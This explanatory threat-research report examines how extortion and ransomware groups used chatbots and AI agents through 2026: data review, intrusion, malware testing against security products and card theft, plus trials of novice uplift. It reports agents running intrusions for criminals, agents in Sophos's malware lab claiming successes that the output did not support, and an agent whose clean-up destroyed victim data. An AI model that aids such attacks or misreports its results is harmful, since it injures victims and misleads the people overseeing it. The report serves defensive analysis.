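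FulcrumSec, an extortion group active since September 2025, used a language model to analyse the data it had stolen, so that it could tell victims exactly what it held and take a firm position in negotiations. The group steals data without encrypting anything, and GuidePoint counted 21 victims that it had claimed. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the group breaks in by simple means and does not need AI for hacking.

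The case fits the idea that data review is a bottleneck, but nobody has shown that the model made FulcrumSec's victims more likely to pay.

Somebody has already tried to sell data analysis as a service. On 25 March 2026, a user called Snow advertised Leak Bazaar on a Russian-speaking forum. The service offered to take data from victims who had refused to pay, remove the junk, extract items such as financial reports and research, and sell them. The supplier would keep 70% of the revenue and the platform 30%. A buyer could pay full price for sole ownership, or half price for data that others could also buy. Snow wanted at least 100 GB of mostly English, unpublished material from companies with revenue above $10 million.

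Snow said that software would do the filtering but human analysts would make the final checks, because algorithms were not enough. Harper found this admission credible but warned that Snow may have exaggerated the technology.

The business seems to have been small. WatchGuard's *Leak Bazaar* and Ransomware.live's *Leakbazaar* both list nine victims. The WatchGuard page gives asking prices from $7,000 to $100,000, and the Ransomware.live page shows no activity in the six months after 10 May 2026. Leak Bazaar's site was down when the tracker last checked it, in August. Snow may have been right that data is hard to refine but wrong about how many people would buy the result. A supplier with a 70% share would get only $7,000 from a $10,000 sale, which may not justify much skilled work. An agent that did most of the sorting could make such small sales worthwhile.

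Data review suits a language model better than any other step in the chain, because the material is mostly text and there is too much of it for people to read. Mistakes also tend to do little harm, because a person can check the few documents the model picks out before the group uses them. Someone still has to judge what would worry the particular victim, and a threat based on a document the model misread could make the whole demand less believable.

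### Negotiation

Some attackers avoid negotiating because paying people to do it would cost too much. Coveware describes groups that automatically encrypt large numbers of internet-connected storage devices and usually set a fairly low, fixed price. If an agent could negotiate at almost no cost, these groups might demand more from victims who could afford it.

Negotiators were also hard to find on anonymous markets. Van Wegberg and colleagues listed "customer service", the work of dealing with victims, among an extortionist's needs, but found nobody selling it, even in a keyword search of all their data. That does not prove that negotiators were scarce. Black Basta kept one on salary, and a group may not want a stranger from a market handling its largest payments.

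Ransom negotiation is done almost entirely in text, and much of it is repetitive, as the recurring themes in LockBit's chats suggest. An agent could answer routine questions at any hour, which would have helped Conti when it left victims waiting for half a day. Deciding on the price is harder to hand over, because the negotiator has to judge how much the victim can pay and whether a refusal is a bluff, and a careless concession could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A victim's professional negotiator might also learn how a particular agent responds and exploit that. The most likely use is therefore an agent that handles the conversation while a person approves each offer.

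### Keeping the infrastructure running

Collier and colleagues studied the people who keep criminal services online. They held eleven interviews with people who ran booters, services that knock websites or gamers offline for a fee, and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from forums and chat channels. They also looked at the businesses around the Zeus malware and at how underground forums are run.

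Booter staff spent most of their time on tedious jobs, such as maintaining servers and answering customers. The largest booters used dozens of servers, which somebody had to rent, configure and move whenever a hosting company stopped hosting them. Competent people willing to do this were in short supply, and a booter could quickly lose its reputation and customers when one of them left. Forum moderators often earned around $20 a month, and some worked for nothing. The work brought little prestige among hackers, and people burned out and closed their services.

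Booters are a much smaller business than ransomware, and eleven interviews are too few to show how common burnout is. But Conti had similar trouble with a larger budget, losing control of infected computers because nobody had paid the bills.

Agents could do much of the maintenance that keeps criminal services online. Checking that a server is running, renewing a web address and fixing routine faults are repetitive tasks with clear results, and using agents would avoid the problem of bored workers quitting. Finding a hosting company that will ignore police complaints may depend on personal contacts, so it could be harder to automate. An agent that prevents breakdowns might be worth more to an operator than one that writes better ransomware.

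### Cash-out

Thieves who stole from bank accounts found it much harder to get the money out than to get the passwords. Florêncio and Herley trace the problem to US rules that make banks reimburse customers for fraudulent transfers. Banks therefore make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password. A thief who wants to keep the money needs a money mule, someone who receives a transfer and sends it on by an irreversible method.

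Suppose a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the bank discovers the fraud, it repays the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who ends up $8,100 short. The thief has in effect stolen from the mule, who may have thought the job was real and is unlikely to be useful again.

Mules were much scarcer than passwords. Florêncio and Herley quote a Cisco estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. In another study they cite, a single botnet collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. If most mules handled one transfer, as Krebs reported, the thieves would have needed roughly 300,000 mules a year to use them all. This shortage would explain why logins sold for so little. A seller who accepts 5% of the balance leaves 95% to whoever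 can empty the account, and would hardly do so if emptying it were easy.

Spammers faced a similar problem with card payments. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the business behind spam from the email to the delivery of the goods. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and bought medicines, fake luxury goods and software from the sites. They could identify the bank that processed the payment for the seller in 76 purchases, and found only 13 banks. Three of these banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam studied.

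A seller who advertised through spam could cheaply replace almost everything except the account for taking card payments. A web address often cost less than $1 and a rented server as little as $30 a month. A new payment account involved a bank, a card network and usually a payment processor, and took days or longer to set up. Levchenko and colleagues therefore saw the banks as a more promising place to disrupt spam than the servers.

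In van Wegberg and colleagues' figures, the cash-out category accounted for about 93% of the revenue from goods and services sold to other criminals. The best-selling items in that category were credit card details. Much of that revenue therefore came from stolen data that buyers still had to turn into cash, rather than from help with cashing out.

Cryptocurrency removed much of this difficulty for ransomware groups. No bank can reverse the victim's payment, and the group needs neither a mule nor an account for card payments. The studies of mules and spam banks are therefore good evidence about older kinds of fraud but a poor guide to what mainly limits ransomware today.

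Collecting ransoms and turning them into cash depends more on people and institutions than on text or code. An agent might move coins between addresses or fill in forms, but it cannot hand over banknotes or make it legal for a company to pay a sanctioned group. GuidePoint says that sanctions have significantly reduced LockBit's ability to make money from victims in the United States, although the group still accounted for about 5% of claimed victims in the second quarter of 2026.

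### What Cl0p did with a thousand victims

In the 2023 attack that RUSI cites, Cl0p used a flaw in MOVEit, a program that companies use to transfer files. The attack was close to a real test of the capacity model because it gave one group a huge increase in access very quickly.

Cl0p seems to have struggled with the volume. Attackers normally contact their victims, but Cl0p gave its victims seven days to contact it. ITPro's *MOVEit cyber attack* reports speculation in the security industry that the group had taken too much data to work out which company it belonged to. According to ReliaQuest's *Ransomware Q2 2023 victim count hits new heights*, Cl0p began naming victims on 14 June and published 89 that month, and the total later approached 250. CyberMaxx's *Ransomware Report Q2 2023* (2023) described the group as still working through a backlog.

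Cl0p also had trouble with negotiation and infrastructure. In July, it complained that companies had told their negotiators to waste its time, according to Cyber Security Hub's *IOTW*. The stolen files were so hard to download from its site that the threat to publish them was weaker. Unit 42 reports that the group announced faster ways of sharing them from 15 August.

Together, these signs support RUSI's view that Cl0p had more victims than it could handle, although some of what the group did may have been deliberate. Asking victims to make contact saves work, and naming them slowly keeps the story in the news.

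Even so, Coveware estimated that Cl0p could earn $75–100 million from the MOVEit campaign, nearly all from a few victims who paid very large ransoms. Siegel of Coveware told BleepingComputer that Cl0p's earlier campaign against users of Accellion's software did well because a fairly high share of a small group of victims paid, while its campaign against GoAnywhere users failed almost totally. Well over 90% of MOVEit victims never negotiated, but there were at least ten times as many direct victims as in either earlier campaign, so Cl0p could concentrate on the largest companies and those most likely to pay.

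Extra access can therefore raise a group's income without raising the number of victims it can handle. Suppose, again for illustration, that one company in 50 would pay $5 million and the rest $200,000 each. A group that can handle four victims and has access to 50 companies would earn at most $5.6 million, from one company paying $5 million and three paying $200,000. With access to 500 companies, it could choose four of the ten that would pay $5 million and earn $20 million from the same number of attacks.

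Cheaper access could also make well-defended companies worth attacking. Coveware calculates an attack's expected income by multiplying the chance of payment by the size of the ransom. A 10% chance of a $3 million ransom is worth $300,000, so an attacker who pays $500,000 for access would expect to lose $200,000. If an agent could find equally good access for $50,000, the attacker would expect to gain $250,000 before other costs.

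The work that follows initial access could still limit how much crime gets done. In the MOVEit attack, the flaw gave Cl0p the files directly, so the group did not have to spread through each company's network. But a group that wants to encrypt a large company's systems still needs skilled intruders after it gets in, so cheaper access would help it much less unless agents could also do that work.

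## What AI agents have done in real attacks

In most documented attacks, agents did the work between the break-in and the encryption. They mapped networks, looked for passwords and gained administrator rights, while people chose the victims and set off the ransomware. In two campaigns, agents did nearly everything. In the earliest cases, criminals used chatbots for writing and coding. By the end of November 2026, investigators had documented affiliates of five ransomware services using agents, or what looked like agents, during intrusions.

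### Chatbots first, then agents

Black Basta's leaked messages date from September 2023 to September 2024. Trellix, a security company that analysed them, found members using ChatGPT to write fraudulent formal letters in English, reword text, rewrite malware in another programming language, fix code and collect information about victims. The users belonged to the core group, and people still carried out the attacks. Members had little reason to exaggerate their use of ChatGPT to one another, so the chats are good evidence of what they used it for, but they don't show how much time it saved.

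Anthropic described a much more extensive use of AI in its August 2025 threat intelligence report. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it. The agent looked for targets, collected logins and helped the attacker get into networks. It also analysed stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The attacker did not encrypt any data, so did not need an operator's ransomware.

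The agent in that case helped with access, intrusion, data review and extortion, tasks that ransomware groups often split among several people. A person still set the goals and gave the agent standing instructions. Anthropic could read both the requests and the agent's replies, which are much better evidence than traces on a victim's network. But a model developer's records cover only its own service, so they are weak evidence of which victims paid or who else took a share.

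The same Anthropic report covers a UK-based seller who offered ransomware kits on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller was closer to an operator than an affiliate, because other people were supposed to carry out the attacks. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or repaired the core parts of the product, such as the encryption, without Claude. The human did the marketing and selling. The forum advertisements don't establish that the kits worked for buyers, and ransomware kits were already cheap.

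### A laboratory for testing malware

In June 2026, Sophos reported on an attacker who had built a lab to test malware against security products. The investigation began when an unfamiliar machine in a customer's environment set off alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026). The machine led Sophos to the attacker's store of code, which included instructions for AI agents.

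The attacker gave several agents separate jobs. One, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules for the others, and another ran the tests. The rest did support work, such as writing documentation and setting up virtual machines. Agents also read published security research and tried to reproduce the methods it described. The laboratory produced nearly 80 software modules to test more than 70 techniques.

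At first, the agents reported that most modules failed. After several rounds of changes, they reported that almost every module got past the security products. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* says that the laboratory's recorded output does not necessarily support that conclusion, and Sophos could not explain the discrepancy. The attacker's tools may therefore have been worse than the agents reported.

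A person reviewed the results and directed each round of work. Another part of the system, for exploring victims' networks, chose its next step from a fixed list without a language model, though it looked as if an AI was running it. Sophos linked the laboratory to known ransomware and data theft operations but did not name the group. The agents did development work, which operators usually handle, and the laboratory would have helped an affiliate only if someone passed on the results.

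### JadePuffer

Sysdig published its analysis of the JadePuffer attack on 1 July 2026. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026), Sysdig judged the attack to be the first publicly documented ransomware operation in which an AI agent scouted the target, collected logins, spread through the network, secured its access and encrypted the data. The attacker seems to have worked alone, without a ransomware service.

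*JADEPUFFER*, an account by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes how an AI agent reached a production server and used a known flaw and an unchanged default key to gain administrator access. The agent then encrypted all 1,342 configuration items for the victim's services, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. None of these methods was new. The attacker changed its requests according to how the system responded instead of working through a prepared list, which is part of the evidence that it was an agent.

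RUSI emphasises that a human still chose the targets and oversaw the attack. The model may have invented the bitcoin address in the ransom note, so the most automated ransomware attack on record could have destroyed a company's data with no prospect of earning money.

ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* nonetheless predicts that such agents are very likely to reshape affiliates' work within six to twelve months. One attack with a doubtful payment address is weak evidence for that forecast. The cases that followed are better evidence because most involved affiliates of working ransomware services.

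### Aurora

Aurora, also written Aur0ra, is a Russian-speaking ransomware group that appeared in spring 2026. Three security companies have published investigations of its use of Cursor, a coding assistant that can act as an agent.

CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* (2026) is based on the publicly accessible home directory of one Aurora affiliate. It held the affiliate's command history, chats with Cursor, stolen data and a copy of the ransomware. Between April and July 2026, this affiliate compromised more than 20 organisations in nine countries and got deep into the networks of 17. Aurora later listed four of them on its leak site.

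CloudSEK describes a fairly modest role for AI. In the final weeks of the record, the affiliate used Cursor to plan attacks and reason through their steps, but deployed the ransomware personally. One attempt, against a company that another group had breached about a year earlier, failed outright. CloudSEK also found that the affiliate used the same methods in the same order on victim after victim, which suggests an experienced intruder who added AI to an established routine.

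Gambit Security looked more closely at what the agent did inside networks. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) reports that the attackers used it against ten targets after giving it logins or an existing way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that they sometimes made open-ended requests, such as asking what rights a user had, and at other times told the agent which tool to use or gave it a plan to follow.

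Abdullahi (2026), in *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*, reports that AI sped up reconnaissance and attempts to exploit flaws. OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks* compares the agent to a junior intruder working a shift with a senior engineer on call. The comparison fits well because the agent could carry out tasks, but someone more experienced had to provide access and decide which tasks were worth doing.

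In the autumn, Sophos published its own findings from Cursor records recovered in late August. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who gave agents logins, targets and objectives. The agents then mapped the network, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved between machines with little further direction. In some networks, they gained control of the system that manages everyone's accounts. Aurora later named three of those victims on its leak site. People still broke into the networks and deployed the ransomware.

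In one instruction that Sophos recovered, a person told the agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try something less noisy. The agent had evidently chosen, or persisted with, an approach likely to alert the defenders, a danger that a novice might not have seen.

### Whether the Aurora reports describe the same people

CloudSEK and Sophos investigated the same ransomware operation, Aurora, but nobody has shown that they observed the same person. CloudSEK describes one affiliate, while Sophos describes the group behind Aurora, which it calls GOLD OGRE, and the associates the group supplied with tools. CloudSEK's affiliate may well be one of those associates. Both companies found Russian speakers using Cursor, and both found victims who later appeared on Aurora's leak site, but these findings could apply to several people in the same group.

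Markovic says that CloudSEK and Gambit apparently used the same open directory, although The Hacker News calls their analyses independent. If they did, adding up the victims in their reports would count some companies twice.

The dates match less closely. The seven breaches Gambit confirmed took place between 8 April and 21 May, while CloudSEK saw Cursor in active use in the final weeks of a record that runs to July. The companies may have looked at different parts of the files, or defined use of the agent differently. Either way, the three investigations of Aurora should count as one case.

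Sophos has high confidence that the core group used AI to test whether its tools would escape detection, then gave its associates similar technology for their attacks. In this account, the operator supplied AI along with the ransomware, so affiliates did not have to set it up themselves. The laboratory that Sophos reported in June would fit this description, since its owner also used Cursor and Anthropic's models and wrote in Russian, but that report named no group.

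### Card theft with almost no supervision

Agents had the most freedom in a campaign against online shops. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes an attacker who wrote instructions in Chinese and used three open-source AI programs to steal payment card details. One program searched for flaws, another exploited them, and a third launched jobs and coordinated the campaign.

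Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the attacker launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Gambit could examine only 48 of the projects, because the other 57 had been deleted. The campaign, which had started in July, took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies. The attacker also placed card-stealing code on five companies' websites.

The human typed 1,951 instructions in 260 sessions, an average of 7.5 per session. In many of them, the human used only a few words to tell the agent to read a report and start, or to ask whether a target was worth the trouble. In late August, the program that searched for flaws completed 633 hours of scanning in 195 hours, so on average more than three scans ran at once, which one person would struggle to do by hand.

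According to the attacker's own review, 101 completed scans cost an average of $25.46 each. If that average held for all 105 September projects, they cost about $2,700 in total, or about $100 for each of the 27 companies known to be compromised. The true cost could be higher, since the average may leave out the later stages of an attack, but it would still be far less than an experienced intruder's share of a ransom.

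The agents also caused damage that the attacker may not have wanted. In one case, an agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data. A ransomware group that had not yet copied the data could lose its leverage over the victim as a result.

Sela relied partly on the agents' own reports of success, which the Sophos laboratory gives reason to distrust. But Gambit also found stolen data on the attacker's server and confirmed malicious code on shops' live websites. These checks supported the agents' claims and make the main finding much stronger than the logs alone would.

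Card theft suits agents partly because it takes fewer steps than ransomware. The thief doesn't have to encrypt files or negotiate with the shop. The campaign is good evidence that agents can find and exploit weak websites at scale, but weaker evidence that they can carry out a ransomware attack, in which the intruder often has to control a whole company network and then persuade someone to pay.

### Affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen

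In October 2026, the security company SOCRadar described a Russian-speaking attacker who worked with the INC and The Gentlemen ransomware services. The attacker filled two roles in the market, breaking into networks and supplying infrastructure to partners. SOCRadar found seven exposed servers containing AI chats, stolen logins and 46 builds of ransomware (Ahmed, 2026, *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*).

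A person wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step, while an agent built on OpenCode, an open-source coding program, carried out the intrusion. SOCRadar called this arrangement "AI-executed, human-approved". The attackers also used AI for administrative work that Conti's staff often did badly. It kept records of victims, stolen logins and progress, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026).

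The records contain 8,257 messages in 133 sessions, so this was sustained use. SOCRadar estimated that the attackers targeted 62 organisations, but that figure does not show how many were successfully extorted.

Much of the attackers' success came from victims' poor security. In one case, a single reused password opened the victim's remote access, servers, backups and security management systems. The attackers' logs record mixed results against the security software that large companies use. An agent could therefore reach much of a badly protected network, but even with a human reviewer it could not reliably get past good defences.

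### 3AM and the schools

An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware service attacked a group of UK schools in September 2026. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu calls it a hybrid attack, in which a person seems to have carried out some parts and an agent others. Apart from the ransomware, the attacker relied mostly on ordinary Windows tools and a few publicly available ones.

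Bitdefender never saw the attacker's computer and found no chat log, so it inferred the use of AI from timing and mistakes. On 13 September, the attacker ran a command, repeated it 41 seconds later and changed one part of it 49 seconds after that. After another 47 seconds, the attacker had completely rewritten it for a different tool. The gaps were similar, but a person would probably need much longer to rewrite a command than to change one word.

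Each of the nine retries arrived after 40 to 101 seconds, however large the change, while moving on to a new task took minutes. Bitdefender thinks a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. Some commands also contained errors typical of a model writing from memory, such as a login method that did not match the manufacturer's manual.

The agent seems to have helped the attacker most with linking the schools' separate account systems, so that an account at one school would work at another. The attacker had to set up both sides of each link correctly and work out why connections failed. Bitdefender thinks this suits a model because the work is mostly reading an error message and trying again.

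Nine retries are a small sample, and an experienced intruder with prepared scripts could produce some of the same timing. Bitdefender also cannot rule out that a person was copying text between a chatbot and the victim's network. In that case, the model would still have written the commands, but it would not have been acting by itself, as an agent does. The evidence that a language model took part is good, but the evidence for an agent is weaker than in the Aurora or INC cases.

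### Rhysida

The most informative record of failure comes from an affiliate of Rhysida, another ransomware service. CloudSEK found this person's server open to the internet and published its findings in late November 2026. The server held ransomware builds, the affiliate's notes in Russian and files taken from victims on four continents.

IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes an affiliate who used the agent OpenCode for reconnaissance, building tools and carrying work over between sessions. A language model doesn't retain a session after it ends, so the affiliate stored notes on each victim and pasted them into the next session. The notes covered the target's background, the access already gained and the rules the agent had to follow, including a rule not to try stolen logins without the affiliate's approval. The affiliate chose the targets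 and approved the sensitive steps.

Most of the affiliate's attempts failed. The affiliate scanned hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw, with no confirmed success, and never found a target for an attack tool built for another. Several waves of password guessing produced no working logins.

The successes came from much simpler weaknesses. Some companies' remote access systems accepted passwords from earlier leaks without requiring a second proof of identity. A forestry company had left the default administrator password on an internal system. The most productive attacks used one unpatched flaw in a data analysis program, and the affiliate's notes contain connection details for more than a hundred databases. ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* (2026) likewise reports that every confirmed entry relied on leaked or default passwords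 or on unpatched software.

IntelFusions concludes that the agent made it easier to keep trying everything at once. That seems right, and a low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little effort. But a skilled affiliate could have used a leaked password without AI, so the record does not show that the agent added any victims.

Attribution is also uncertain. Five days earlier, the security company Hunt.io examined overlapping infrastructure and concluded that a Chinese-speaking crew was using tools written by a Russian speaker. CloudSEK argues that the Russian notes and the Rhysida builds indicate a Russian-speaking affiliate. The notes are strong evidence about who used this server, but several criminals can share infrastructure.

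### Roles and degree of automation

The table sorts the cases by role and by how much of the work AI did. "Online retailers" refers to the card theft campaign. A case can appear in several rows, and a blank cell means only that no investigator reported such use.

| Role | AI helped with text, code or plans | AI did much of the work under direction | AI did nearly all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets and getting in | | Data extortion (2025); INC and The Gentlemen; Rhysida | Online retailers |
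| Moving through the network | | Data extortion (2025); Aurora; INC and The Gentlemen; 3AM (inferred) | JadePuffer; online retailers |
| Writing and testing malware | Black Basta | Ransomware seller (2025); Sophos' testing laboratory | |
| Deploying ransomware | | | JadePuffer |
| Reviewing stolen data | | Data extortion (2025); FulcrumSec | |
| Making the demand | | Data extortion (2025) | JadePuffer (ransom note) |
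| Negotiating | | | |
| Records and coordination | | INC and The Gentlemen; Rhysida | Online retailers |
| Cash-out | | | |

The table lists more cases for moving through the network than for any other step. Skilled labour is expensive at this step, so using agents here could let a group take on more attacks. An affiliate who can leave an agent searching for passwords in one network can start work on another. None of the investigators measured whether affiliates completed more attacks as a result.

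Agents have also begun to add to the supply of access to victims' systems. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the campaign took ten days. The Rhysida affiliate got in with leaked passwords, so logins stolen by one criminal's agent could help another criminal who uses no AI.

Nobody has reported an AI agent negotiating a settlement with a victim or laundering the proceeds. CloudSEK gained access to a finished Aurora negotiation and traced the payment, but did not attribute the negotiation or the payment to AI. Investigators would find it hard to tell a model's messages from a person's, particularly when attackers already reuse the same phrases, so the blank row for negotiation is weaker evidence than it looks that agents have not done this. In the Aurora case, people also kept the decision to deploy ransomware for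 themselves, perhaps because encryption reveals the attack to the victim and cannot be taken back.

### What "AI-linked" can mean

According to a figure from October 2026, 84% of ransomware attacks were "AI-linked". The term covers attackers who used a chatbot to correct the grammar in a ransom note as well as those who left an agent to take over a company's network. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents carried out most attacks.

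Baciu distinguishes three kinds of AI attack. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware. In an AI-assisted attack, people build the tools and use AI to speed up the work. In an AI-operated attack, the model chooses commands, reads the results and adjusts. Black Basta's use of ChatGPT would make its attacks AI-linked at most, while JadePuffer was AI-operated.

Suppose that out of 100 ransomware attacks, 70 began with an email that a chatbot had polished, another 12 used malware that a model had helped to write, and an agent carried out 2 more. Then 84% of the attacks would be AI-linked, but agents would have carried out only 2%. The AI-linked share would still be 84% if agents had carried out 60 of those 84 attacks. Readers therefore can't tell from the share of AI-linked attacks how many agents carried out, unless the publisher also reports each kind of AI use separately.

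Bitdefender's own research on about 700,000 security incidents produced a different 84% figure, the share of high-severity attacks in which intruders used legitimate tools already on the victim's computers. A tool's presence in an attack is poor evidence of how much it contributed, and this applies to language models as well.

Investigators also have difficulty detecting AI use. Bitdefender studied the 3AM intrusion command by command and still could not identify the model or confirm that a program was running it. An analyst who has only a phishing email or finished malware has much less evidence. Any estimate for the whole ransomware market therefore depends heavily on guesses about attacks where nobody saw the attacker's side, and the 84% figure is not a sound measure of how far agents have spread.

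### Who gets caught, and who publishes

The Aurora, INC and Rhysida findings all come from servers that attackers left open to the internet, and Gambit also worked from the card thief's server. Affiliates who make that mistake may not be typical. More careful attackers might get better results from agents, or might avoid commercial models because they don't want a company in another country to have a record of their crimes.

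Agents also leave chat logs, plans and progress notes that make their use easier to detect, while someone who works by hand may leave only a list of commands. An investigator who examines several criminals' servers will quickly notice the one with thousands of AI messages. On a victim's systems, however, a command from an agent can look the same as one from a person. AI use therefore probably looks more common than it is in evidence from exposed servers, and rarer than it is in incident reports.

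Security companies choose which findings to publish, and an open server with no AI on it is less newsworthy. They have not said how many open servers they examined. The few published cases may also overlap. CloudSEK described an affiliate of The Gentlemen who used an AI assistant, and this person could be among the attackers that SOCRadar found later.

These companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe. Sela ends a summary of the retail campaign by telling organisations to buy security products that match the speed of AI. News coverage can make attacks sound more automated still. Bitdefender was careful to call the 3AM attack a hybrid. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) keeps the word in its headline, but its summary line refers to "AI-automated attacks".

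Several findings are more believable because they go against the companies' commercial interest in alarming customers. Sophos reported that agents' claims of success did not match the test output. CloudSEK reported many failures by the Rhysida affiliate and said that passwords and patches would have stopped the attacks that worked.

### Whether agent use is still rare

Skilled intruders' use of AI agents can no longer safely be called rare. By the end of November 2026, investigators had reported the use of AI in intrusions by affiliates of Aurora, INC, The Gentlemen, 3AM and Rhysida. These affiliates had real victims, and some had used agents for weeks. Earlier in the year, RUSI's Lyne and MacColl judged that ransomware criminals rarely used AI in this way, which was reasonable when JadePuffer and Anthropic's data extortion case were the main public examples.

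The cases do not show that such use is common either. Dozens of ransomware groups are active at once, and LockBit had nearly 200 affiliates at its height. If three affiliates of a service that size used agents, they would be less than 2% of the total, but the service would still appear on a list of groups linked to AI.

RUSI also judged that criminals are unlikely to adopt fully autonomous ransomware widely, and that judgement has held up better. People directed the work in every affiliate case, and JadePuffer is the only attack in this record in which an agent deployed the ransomware. But the retail campaign shows that criminals will let agents run with very little supervision when the crime is simple enough, so the judgement may not hold for long.

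The autumn cases fit less well with RUSI's view that criminals change their methods mostly when income falls. The Aurora and Rhysida records contain no sign that the affiliates turned to agents because their old methods had stopped working, and they were still getting in with leaked passwords. Adding an agent to a familiar routine costs little and carries little risk. Criminals may therefore adopt agents for single tasks well before they see a reason to reorganise the business.

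## Whether novices or skilled offenders gain more

Most of the affiliates caught using agents in 2026 already knew how to break into networks, so their cases are poor evidence about what an agent would do for a novice. Some researchers have given AI models to volunteers and measured how well they hacked, and the results lean towards novices gaining more. Others have read what offenders tell one another about using AI, and these accounts suggest that skilled users gain more.

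### A trial with 157 volunteers

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried to break into practice computer systems, and the researchers gave AI to a randomly chosen half. Because the choice was random, a difference in results between the halves is unlikely to come from the kind of person who chooses to use AI.

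The challenges covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains, each a series of tasks that led to a complete attack. Participants with AI used leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team's follow-up paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), adds that people had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. The model could suggest a step, but the person had to carry it out.

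| Effect of having AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| Completing the harder chains | Nearly all failed with or without AI | Nearly all failed with or without AI |

Most estimates for completing whole chains were statistically insignificant, and so were the speed gains. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on.

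AI can help many more novices complete the first task of an attack while adding few complete attacks. Suppose 48 of 100 novices complete the first of four tasks without AI, and 80 of 100 complete it with AI. If half of the remaining novices fail at each of the three later tasks, 6 complete the attack without AI and 10 complete it with AI. AI has added 32 successes on the first task but only four complete attacks. A trial of ordinary size would easily detect the first difference but probably miss the second.

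*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a much smaller study, suggests how agents might help newcomers get started. One of its two authors, a computer science undergraduate who had never hacked anything, attempted challenges from an Austrian competition with an agent's help. She found that the agent gave her an overview of the field and a structure to work in, and let her try many strategies quickly. However, she had about six years of experience running computer systems, so she was not new to computing. A single case cannot show how much other novices would gain.

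### What an insignificant result shows

A result is statistically insignificant when chance alone could fairly easily have produced a difference as large as the one observed. AI may still have a substantial effect, particularly if the trial was small.

If 14 of 40 novices with AI finished an attack, compared with 7 of 40 without it, the difference would be 17.5 percentage points, close to RAND's figure for novices. A standard 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about 1 point worse with AI to 36 points better. The result would therefore be consistent with AI having no effect or with it tripling the number of novices who succeed.

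Comparing the gains of two groups is harder still. Suppose 24 of 40 technical people finish with AI and 22 of 40 without it, a gain of 5 points. Novices would then seem to gain 12.5 points more, but the interval for that gap would run from 16 points in favour of technical people to 41 in favour of novices. RAND's figures of 18 and 5 are therefore a reason to suspect that novices gained more, and Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence limited.

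*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists having too few participants among the main threats to such trials, because a small trial can miss a real effect or give an estimate too imprecise to trust. The guidelines recommend reporting the size of an effect with its uncertainty interval, instead of sorting results into significant and insignificant. They also advise treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, tasks and AI system.

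The results on the harder chains are more informative because nearly everyone failed. If 80 people with AI attempted a chain and none finished, the true success rate for people like them would probably be below 4%. That would be good evidence against a large effect. RAND's trial is therefore fairly strong evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable most people to complete a difficult attack in a day, but it leaves open how much they helped with an easy one.

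The speed figures have a different weakness, because they include only people who finished. Suppose one novice takes four hours without AI and two with it, while a weaker novice finishes only with AI, in six hours. AI has helped both, yet the average time among those who finish is four hours either way. RAND's figure of 2.2 could therefore understate how much AI helped novices.

### What offenders write on forums

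Hughes and colleagues had no control group, but they studied people who were already discussing or committing cybercrime. They searched their archive for terms such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and kept every matching thread whole so that replies would make sense. They found 808,526 threads, then removed those that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 up to December 2025.

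Two researchers closely read 3,203 of these threads and grouped their findings into themes. They drew 300 threads at random across forums and dates, and another 300 at random from topics a program had identified. A language model selected the other 2,603. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours looking through copies of the forums.

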